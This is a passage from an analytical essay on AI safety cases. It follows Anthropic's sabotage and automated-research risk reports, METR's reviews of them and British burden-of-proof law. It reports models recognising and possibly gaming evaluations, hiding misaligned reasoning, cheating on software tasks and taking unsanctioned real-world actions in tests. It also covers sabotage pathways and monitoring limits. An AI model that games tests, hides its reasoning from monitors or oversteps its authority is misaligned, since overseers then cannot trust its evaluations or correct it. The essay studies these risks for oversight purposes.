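Human experts also read the same reports and share the same blind spots, but it is easier to find a human expert with unusual experience than a leading language model with unusual training data. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the estimators have much the same design as the systems they assess. A developer that used models closely related to M to estimate whether M held back would have trouble convincing anyone.

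The other objection is that a procedure can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. Barrett and colleagues value reproducibility because outsiders find it hard to trust a number they cannot reproduce. Repeating the procedure would show that the developer reported the panel's answer honestly, but not that the answer was accurate.

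Lorenz and Fritz offer a better defence, which is that anyone can change one input and run the panel again, whereas a human panel would have to meet again. In one task, a briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The researchers found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question, and got estimates from GPT-5.1 within 6% of the human median.

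M's developer and reviewer could use the same technique to find weights. They could ask panels built on several models for the probability of S, with and without the outside team's 55% in the briefing. The difference would indicate how much B1 matters, and neither party would have chosen the number. They would need to agree on the wording and the models before the first run, because otherwise the developer could keep rewording the briefing until it got the answer it wanted.

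### Finding the doubts in the first place

Researchers have also tried using language models to find defeaters. An early study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023), asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two experts gave its answers an average of 1.4 on a scale where 1 is fully correct and 5 is wrong. This showed that the model could answer questions about the notation and invent examples, but not that it could find weaknesses in a real safety case.

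Later researchers generated about 170 defeaters for two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where, and why. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

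The lowest value exaggerates the disagreement. It is for the explanations of why something was wrong with the cruise control. Both experts thought most of these were good and gave most of the defeaters the top mark, but they did not agree on which ones deserved less. With marks distributed this way, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, and the experts agreed on 56%.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program that predicted the ratings fairly well, with an average F1 score (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) of 0.84. Such a program could help sort a long list of defeaters. But the ratings measure how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, and a well-written defeater can still be false or trivial. Gohar and colleagues consider such tools promising but note that they cover a limited range of defeaters and still depend on human judgement.

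Barrett and colleagues would use language models only as one aid among several. To counter the one-sidedness that Nancy Leveson criticised, they recommend that the writers of a safety case first criticise their own work, then give it to colleagues who did not write it, and finally to outsiders whose job is to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers said they found it partly because, unlike the writers, they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

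## Sabotage risk in Claude models: one conclusion, different weights

Anthropic has twice given outsiders a full written argument about the danger from its own models and published their reviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in 2025 and 2026. Both times it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted some of the reasons for it.

Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help.

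### The pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025. They describe it as practice for reporting on more capable models, for which Anthropic's policy would require such a document. They call it a risk report because they were estimating the existing risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a preset level. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

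Agreement is easier without a threshold. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a probability, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept the words "very low".

Anthropic (2025) based the conclusion on three claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
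2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then assessed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, or leaking company secrets. For each pathway it rated every reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. These ratings are the developer's weights, though they only rank the reasons. Anthropic rated the absence of dangerous goals at least as high as monitoring in eight of the nine pathways, and as strong in three: widespread poor work on safety research, corrupted training data, and attempts to influence government decisions. Leaking secrets has the least protection, with one moderate reason and several weak ones.

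Anthropic also listed findings that would make the report inapplicable to a later model. One was that a new method let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 in tests of sabotage ability. These are in effect defeaters written down before anyone has evidence for them. By these criteria, the report applied to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were Anthropic's newest models when it was published.

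### What METR could check

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. According to Bowman and colleagues, both endorsed the risk estimate but questioned some of the evidence and arguments.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. The public version omits some details of how Anthropic trains its models, filters their data and changes them between generations. METR considered these redactions reasonable. Only the details comparing Opus 4 with the models before and after it mattered to METR's assessment. These included estimates of computing power, which METR could not directly verify.

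METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunication, revised the report and changed how it trained newer models.

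This was probably the most valuable result of the review. METR found an undercutting defeater by asking a question, without running a test. If training teaches a model to leave harmful thoughts out of its written reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of innocent motives.

The procedure still fell well short of an independent assessment. METR examined Anthropic's argument using mostly Anthropic's evidence, although it could draw on its own earlier measurements of the length of software tasks Claude models can complete. It had permission to interview staff to check the checklist answers, but interviewed only one employee before publishing. A company determined to mislead its reviewer could probably have done so.

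Anthropic also read METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and requested no changes in 2025. In 2026 it had the right to veto publication. Because METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. But even an unused veto can make a reviewer more careful about what it writes, and METR wants future agreements to cover only the redaction of sensitive information.

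### Why METR agreed in 2025

METR agreed with the first claim and with Anthropic's conclusion on all nine pathways. It "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal.

Anthropic had argued that a model with hidden goals would need to recognise tests across hundreds of varied scenarios, behave well in all of them, and never mention why. Opus 4 seemed too unreliable to do this. METR replied that recognising a test and keeping quiet about it might be simple, and that training could turn both into habits. The second claim does not rule this out, because it covers only complex tasks. That gap also weakens the third claim, which relies on tests that a model with such habits could pass.

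METR still thought hidden goals were unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Both reasons would weaken as models improved.

### The Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It made four claims this time:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals.
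2. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Its limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security are in place.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR mostly agrees with the first claim, agrees with the second and fourth, and marks the third "Uncertain".

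The main disagreement was over whether the alignment assessment would have detected dangerous goals if they existed. METR expected that models could recognise many of its scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more. In one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in over 10% of METR's runs, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, though METR did not consider the comparison rigorous.

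METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five had originally thought this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

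A single fact can affect both sides of an argument. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again in March. In the second version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR drops two significant and six minor objections and fully agrees with the first claim. It remains uncertain about the third, and its overall conclusion is unchanged.

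### Two argument graphs with the same conclusion

The table sets out what METR thought of each support for the conclusion.

| Support | METR on Opus 4 (2025) | METR on Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities are too limited for serious sabotage | Agrees | Agrees, but finds the evidence thin |
| Tests found no dangerous goals, and the model could not have hidden them | Mostly agrees | Agrees that tests found none, but is uncertain whether the model could have hidden them |
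| Earlier models gave little cause for concern | A reason to think hidden goals unlikely | Not strong reassurance, because training may have changed too much |
| Weeks of public use without a major incident | Not a stated reason | METR would be less confident without it |

In the argument graph for Opus 4.6, the alignment assessment has the same role as test score A1 in the invented dispute over model M. METR accepts the result but doubts the inference drawn from it. One of Anthropic's own claims is that the model cannot hide its goals. If that claim is entered in Carneades as a premise, rather than its opposite as an exception that METR must establish, a reviewer who is unsure whether the claim is true can set the assessment aside.

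Some invented weights show how Anthropic and METR can still agree. Suppose both give a weight of 0.8 to the argument from the assessment, 0.5 to the argument from limited abilities and monitoring, and 0.3 to the argument against the conclusion, which is based on the observed misbehaviour. Suppose also that METR merges limited abilities with the record of public use into a single argument with a weight of 0.6. Anthropic's best supporting argument is the assessment, while METR sets the assessment aside and relies on the merged argument. With the settings used for M, both accept the conclusion by clear and convincing evidence. Without the record of public use, METR's best argument would have a weight of 0.5, which is enough only for a preponderance. METR said that it would be less confident in that case, but not that its verdict would change.

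The remaining disagreement also extends to individual pathways. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight pathways in the 2026 report because these relied on the alignment assessment. The three were poor safety research, corrupted training data and influence on government decisions. In 2025, Anthropic had rated the absence of dangerous goals as strong reassurance for the same three.

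METR's agreement on Opus 4.6 thus rests largely on the model's limited abilities, the safeguards around it, and its record in public use. One advantage of the record is that Anthropic did not design it as a test. But it covered only weeks, and Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation about failure-free testing shows that a short clean record proves little about rare disasters. A model with dangerous goals might also wait for a better opportunity. Above all, the record does not exist until after release, so a board cannot use it to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic left most such evidence out of the pilot report so that it could apply the same reasoning to later models.

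### Models that suspect a test

Evidence that models recognise tests has grown since the pilot. In 2025 Anthropic found clear written signs of such awareness in about 5% of the conversations in an automated audit of Opus 4, and little change in behaviour when they appeared. But written signs can miss much of this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AISI, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) and disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

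The latest figure is for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December.

This weakens the argument from the alignment assessment. Suppose a model has a dangerous goal that it acts on in 1% of scenarios when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, 1,000 independent scenarios are almost certain to expose it. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only 40 scenarios can expose it, and the chance of catching it drops to about 33%. If the rate of misbehaviour were 10% instead of 1%, those 40 scenarios would still have about a 98.5% chance of exposing it. The assessment therefore remains useful for detecting common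 faults but is much less useful for detecting rare ones, which matter most for sabotage.

That is the worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. The 96% figure does not show how often suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring this. In 43% of transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

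The uncertainty has already led to a disagreement about results. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether better training or awareness of the tests explains the improvement. To settle this, testers would need to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, rather than run more tests of the same kind.

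### Later reports

Anthropic's broader risk report in late February 2026 covered the same pathways, along with the risk from automated research. In April, Anthropic put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicate that by November Anthropic was describing the alignment risk of Mythos 5.2 in terms of changes from its earlier reports. This avoids repetition, but readers have to go back to the earlier reports to find out which arguments the new verdict still depends on.

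Some of those arguments have held up less well than others. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) already considered the pilot's combination of limited capability, alignment and control inadequate for the models of late 2025. The absence of major incidents is also harder to cite for later models. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The tests ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so they provide little evidence about ordinary use, but they show that a model can cause real harm before its release.

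The conclusion therefore depends more on monitoring, which Anthropic rated in 2025 as strong for only one of the nine pathways. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but its December tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

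## Automated research risk: a reviewer finds the argument inadequate

METR accepted most of Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage but was harsher about the part of the company's risk assessment that covers AI models doing scientific research in place of people. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that.

### A short argument for a very low risk

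Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) spends five pages on automated research and development. Anthropic has three worries about it. Rapid progress in a field such as weapons could upset the balance of power within or between countries. A model with dangerous goals could exploit technology it helped invent. And if models speed up AI research, every other risk from AI could arrive sooner. Anthropic guesses that this threat is the most likely to transform the world, but its staff could not agree on a probability.

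The conclusion is that a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very unlikely. It depends on three premises:

1. Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point where it could fully automate the work of research in key fields.
2. AI research can serve as an early proxy for the other fields.
3. While full automation remains out of reach, the risk is low.

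Nearly all the evidence concerns the first premise, and most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to provide much of it. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. It scored 0.613 on a second set. Anthropic had decided in advance that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, so this test no longer ruled out equivalence. The model solved about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of a public software benchmark. Anthropic also tracks how fast its models improve. It found roughly steady progress over the previous year but had little confidence in that finding.

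The main evidence was therefore the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had also used in its sabotage report. The key question asked how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to tools and scaffolding (the software around a model). Anthropic reported that nobody gave this a probability above 50%. Employees said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

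The threshold in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its working test is whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The survey bears on full automation, because a model that cannot replace one junior researcher presumably cannot replace a whole team. It is much less relevant to acceleration, yet Anthropic concluded that its models met neither part of the threshold.

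### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) classifies objections as minor, significant or critical. METR raised no critical objections, which are those that would make it reject the main conclusion.

Its most far-reaching objection is to the third premise. Suppose AI models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people still chose what to study. Research would not be fully automated, but it could become much faster and bring the dangers Anthropic describes. So evidence that full automation is out of reach does not establish that the risk is low.

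METR also wanted an argument for the second premise, that AI research will give early warning of automation in other fields. METR thinks this is probably true, but Anthropic only assumed it. Comparing models with human experts in several fields would help. METR did not investigate the question itself because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Two other significant objections concern the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. Based on its own randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work. It is especially sceptical of guesses about how much a model the respondent has barely used could improve with better tools. However, employees might overrate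 the model as easily as underrate it.

METR's minor objections are that the survey was small, that its wording could have encouraged reassuring answers, and that Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers suggested more risk. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample, finding none who held the opposite view would be compatible with about 17% of the staff holding it. The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR read summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

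### A miscounted answer

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covers Anthropic's report as published, while the updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped two objections from the updated version, one significant and one minor.

The significant error was that Anthropic had miscounted the survey. One of the five employees it followed up with never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

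The minor objection was that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result. This made the finding sound stronger, because employees who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would.

Anthropic also answered METR's questions and shared some unpublished evidence, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes and its results on a capability index. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough. The expected corrections did not resolve the other four significant objections, because answering those would take new evidence or a better argument. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

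METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on other evidence. It had measured the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, and it knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field during months of public use. With only Anthropic's published evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but it was "Uncertain" whether that claim was enough to establish even a low risk.

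### The dispute as a graph

Neither Anthropic nor METR drew an argument graph. The following one is a reconstruction, and all its weights are invented.

- **R**, the main statement: the risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research is very low.
- **F**, a premise: Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
- **V**, an argument for F: the staff survey.
- **K**, Anthropic's argument for R: F is true, and the risk is very low while F is true.
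- **X**, METR's argument for R: its own measurements, and months of public use without a credible report of dangerous automation.
- **W**, an argument against R: Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark in one set of research tasks, and the median employee thought it had doubled their productivity.

K has two exceptions. First, AI could dramatically accelerate research without fully automating it, which METR supports with its scenario where humans only choose the direction (argument G). Second, models could automate another dangerous field before AI research. METR did not make argument W, but it belongs in the graph because Anthropic's own results provide some evidence against R.

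The table sorts METR's objections by type of defeater.

| Type | Objection | What it attacks | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting | AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | The step from F to R | Significant |
| Undercutting | AI research may not give early warning for other fields | The step from F to R | Significant |
| Undercutting | "Below 50%" covers everything from 0% to 50% | The step from the survey to F | Significant |
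| Undermining | Employees may judge AI's effects badly | The survey | Significant |
| Undermining | The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | The survey | Minor |
| Undermining | The follow-ups may have influenced employees | The survey | Minor |
| Undermining | Only 16 people took part | The survey | Minor |
| Undermining | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | The reported result | Significant (original review only) |
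| Undermining | Anthropic omitted the word "modest" | The reported result | Minor (original review only) |

There are no rebutting defeaters, because METR had no evidence that the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed. Under Assurance 2.0, R would still count as unsupported until Anthropic dealt with the objections. Adding X as an alternative argument would not help, since both arguments would have to succeed. Anthropic would have to repair K or remove it from the case.

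Whether K survives the objection about other fields depends on who has the burden of proof. If the possibility that another field comes first is an exception, K stands, because METR offered no evidence for it. If Anthropic's claim about early warning is an assumption in the Carneades sense, K fails, because METR has questioned the claim and Anthropic has not yet defended it. METR's request for an explicit argument suggests the second reading, but the calculation below uses the first, which is more favorable to Anthropic.

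### Two audiences, and one of them without its own evidence

Suppose the Carneades settings are the same as for model M, so clear and convincing evidence requires a weight above 0.5 and a margin above 0.2. Suppose also that F and the exceptions to K must meet that standard.

| Audience | V (survey) | G (acceleration) | K (Anthropic's argument) | X (METR's evidence) | W (against R) | Does K apply? | R by preponderance? | R by clear and convincing evidence? |
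|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | None | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR, with the published report alone | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | None | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| METR, with weaker evidence of its own | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |

For Anthropic, the survey establishes F and the acceleration exception fails, so K applies and outweighs W by 0.7 to 0.3. METR reaches the same totals with X. K fails for METR because the survey is too weak to establish F, and even if METR accepts F because of its own measurements, the acceleration exception excludes K.

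The third row shows what METR meant by "inadequate". Without X, no applicable argument supports R, while W still counts against it. The claim that the risk is not very low then meets the preponderance standard but not the clear and convincing evidence standard. This matches METR's statement that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had been relying only on the report.

METR's verdict on R therefore depends on the weight of X. If the weight is above 0.5, R meets both standards. Between 0.3 and 0.5 it meets only preponderance, and at 0.3 or below it meets neither. None of METR's objections affects X, so METR could have raised more like them and still agreed with the conclusion.

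The crux for Anthropic's audience is whether acceleration short of full automation would be dangerous. Raising G from 0.2 to 0.6 would exclude K and leave R unsupported. Under a preponderance standard for exceptions, 0.2 would already be enough to exclude K.

### Which evidence to collect first

The acceleration objection would defeat Anthropic's argument even if the survey were perfect. The objection about the 50% option would by itself defeat the survey, because someone who sees a 40% chance of the model replacing junior researchers within three months can hardly say that it is not close. The minor objections do not make the survey useless, though more respondents and neutral wording would improve it.

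Three of METR's four recommendations are about the survey. METR recommends that Anthropic let employees choose a probability below 1% or write in their own, recruit more of them and describe how much they had used the model, and word the questions neutrally. These changes are easy and worth making. But in the graph, they would not change the result for METR, because the acceleration exception would still exclude K.

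Anthropic should start with the fourth recommendation, which is to look for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power a given result requires) and in spending on AI research. In its list, METR rates the objections about acceleration and the survey's answer options as equally "significant", so a reader could easily miss that repairing the survey achieves little until Anthropic has dealt with acceleration. The graph is most useful for showing this order of priority.

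The graph also shows how a credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated research on, say, pathogens could overturn the agreement. The report would remove much of X, and METR has no other applicable argument for R.

The reliance on X limits what Anthropic can conclude from METR's agreement. METR says its review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. As with sabotage, a record of public use exists only after a model is released, so it cannot justify the release. For a new model, Anthropic would need the kind of internal argument that METR found inadequate.

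### What the graph hides

R contains the words "very low", which Anthropic does not quantify. Anthropic also writes that the limits of Opus 4.6 are sufficient to consider the risk "low", then concludes from the same limits that it is "very low". The graph combines what may be two statements into one, and an audience might accept one but not the other. Other vague phrases, such as "very close to" and "key domains", are just as easy to overlook once they are inside a box labelled F.

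Much of the evidence is also not public. METR saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and could discuss them with Anthropic's staff. Outsiders who copy METR's weights are trusting its judgement of documents they cannot read. They also cannot tell from a weight such as 0.7 whether it came from a published measurement or a private conversation.

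Finally, whoever draws the graph has a lot of control over the result. If G had a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the acceleration exception would fail, and K would apply for anyone who accepted F on the basis of METR's measurements. If W were left out, METR would still have no argument for R from the report alone, but the graph would no longer favour the opposite conclusion. A developer and a reviewer would do better to agree on the structure before either assigns any weights.

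### Rewriting the threshold

The parties also need to agree on what the threshold means, and Anthropic has changed its wording several times. In March 2025 it separated two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capabilities. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted on 10 February that the first level was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and introduced the test of whether two years of progress are compressed into one.

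Readers noticed that this test could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. The difference matters for Opus 4.6, because the median employee surveyed thought it had doubled their productivity. If the test means productivity, Anthropic's main evidence that the model was below the threshold would also have been evidence that the model had reached it, although METR's doubts about self-assessment apply to that estimate too.

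Anthropic chose the first reading. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 2 April, sets two alternative conditions. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training 9 times more effective in a year, so a doubled rate means a factor of about 81, equal to two years of normal progress (9 × 9).

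This version answers part of METR's acceleration objection, because the threshold now clearly covers fast progress even when humans are still involved. But it makes the verdict depend on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

In July, Anthropic revised the condition again to require that progress also be double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Without help from AI, other obstacles would by now have slowed this to 4 points, but AI keeps it at 10. Under the April wording, the rate has more than doubled, from 4 to 10, but under the July wording it would have to reach 20.

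Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same speed instead of accelerating. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic's models are getting closer to it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

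Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to follow but acceptable, though he objects to the general practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, he argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because otherwise they will find reasons to excuse each new model. He accepts that developers sometimes have to relax a rule, but wants much stronger grounds for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

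A change to another threshold shows the danger. Anthropic's policy on novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. In a graph, this change would alter the statement at the top and reverse the verdict, while leaving every argument about the models' abilities intact. A developer that revises a threshold could reduce suspicion by publishing its verdict under both wordings, at least for models it had already begun to assess.

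### The next version of the argument

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic still considers its models below the threshold but is less confident about it. Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

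The new argument deals with some of METR's objections. It discusses the speed of research directly. Anthropic interviewed people about progress in other fields, which is a start on the missing argument about early warning. But the evidence is thin. As Mowshowitz points out, the estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person.

Anthropic also has a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. An unreleased model, "Model 2", scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is more informative than asking employees whether a probability is above or below 50%, because it shows how far below 85% a model scores. But the 85% is Anthropic's own estimate, and a test of whether models can replace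 researchers provides little evidence of how much they speed researchers up. To estimate that speedup, Anthropic still has to compare its progress with an imagined year in which nobody had AI to help.

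## Who must prove safety in British law and in AI regulation

Anthropic sets its own rules, so it could rewrite its threshold for automated research while its models were approaching that threshold. A legal system can prevent this by deciding, before any dispute, who has to prove what and how strong the proof must be. British safety law has done this for decades and puts much of the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The first laws on advanced AI make developers explain their safety decisions but largely let them decide how much proof is enough.

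### Gross disproportion

The leading British case concerns a miner, Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which replied that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the widow did not have to prove that preventing the breach was "reasonably practicable", because the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not.

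In 1949 the Court of Appeal explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner can leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies this test to all duties to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It counts the cost of installing and running a precaution, including lost production, but ignores whether the company can afford it. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but its guide to cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 public inquiry. Costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice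 for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public before they count as grossly disproportionate.

Suppose this test applied to model M. Trying the better tools on the remaining tasks would cost $2 million and would be expected to prevent $500,000 worth of harm. The cost is four times the benefit, so the developer could refuse if the law set the limit at three times, but would have to try the tools if it were ten. The developer and the reviewer could agree on both figures and still disagree about what the law required.

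Some lawyers question the test. The trade magazine SHP reports that Lord Mance criticised it in the leading judgment in a later case, *Baker*. Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that *Edwards* was a civil claim under an older statute, whereas the main duties in modern law carry criminal penalties. In June 2025 the HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

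### The burden on the accused

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* extends the burden to criminal trials. If the offence is a failure to do what was reasonably practicable, the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The accused has to meet the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, as a contributor explains in *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion on a forum for safety professionals. The prosecution still has to show that the accused exposed people to a risk, meaning a possibility of danger, but not that anyone was hurt.

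In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. He answered, in Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, that defendants should already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the law requires them to. On this view, section 40 only requires a company to produce the reasoning behind a decision it has already made.

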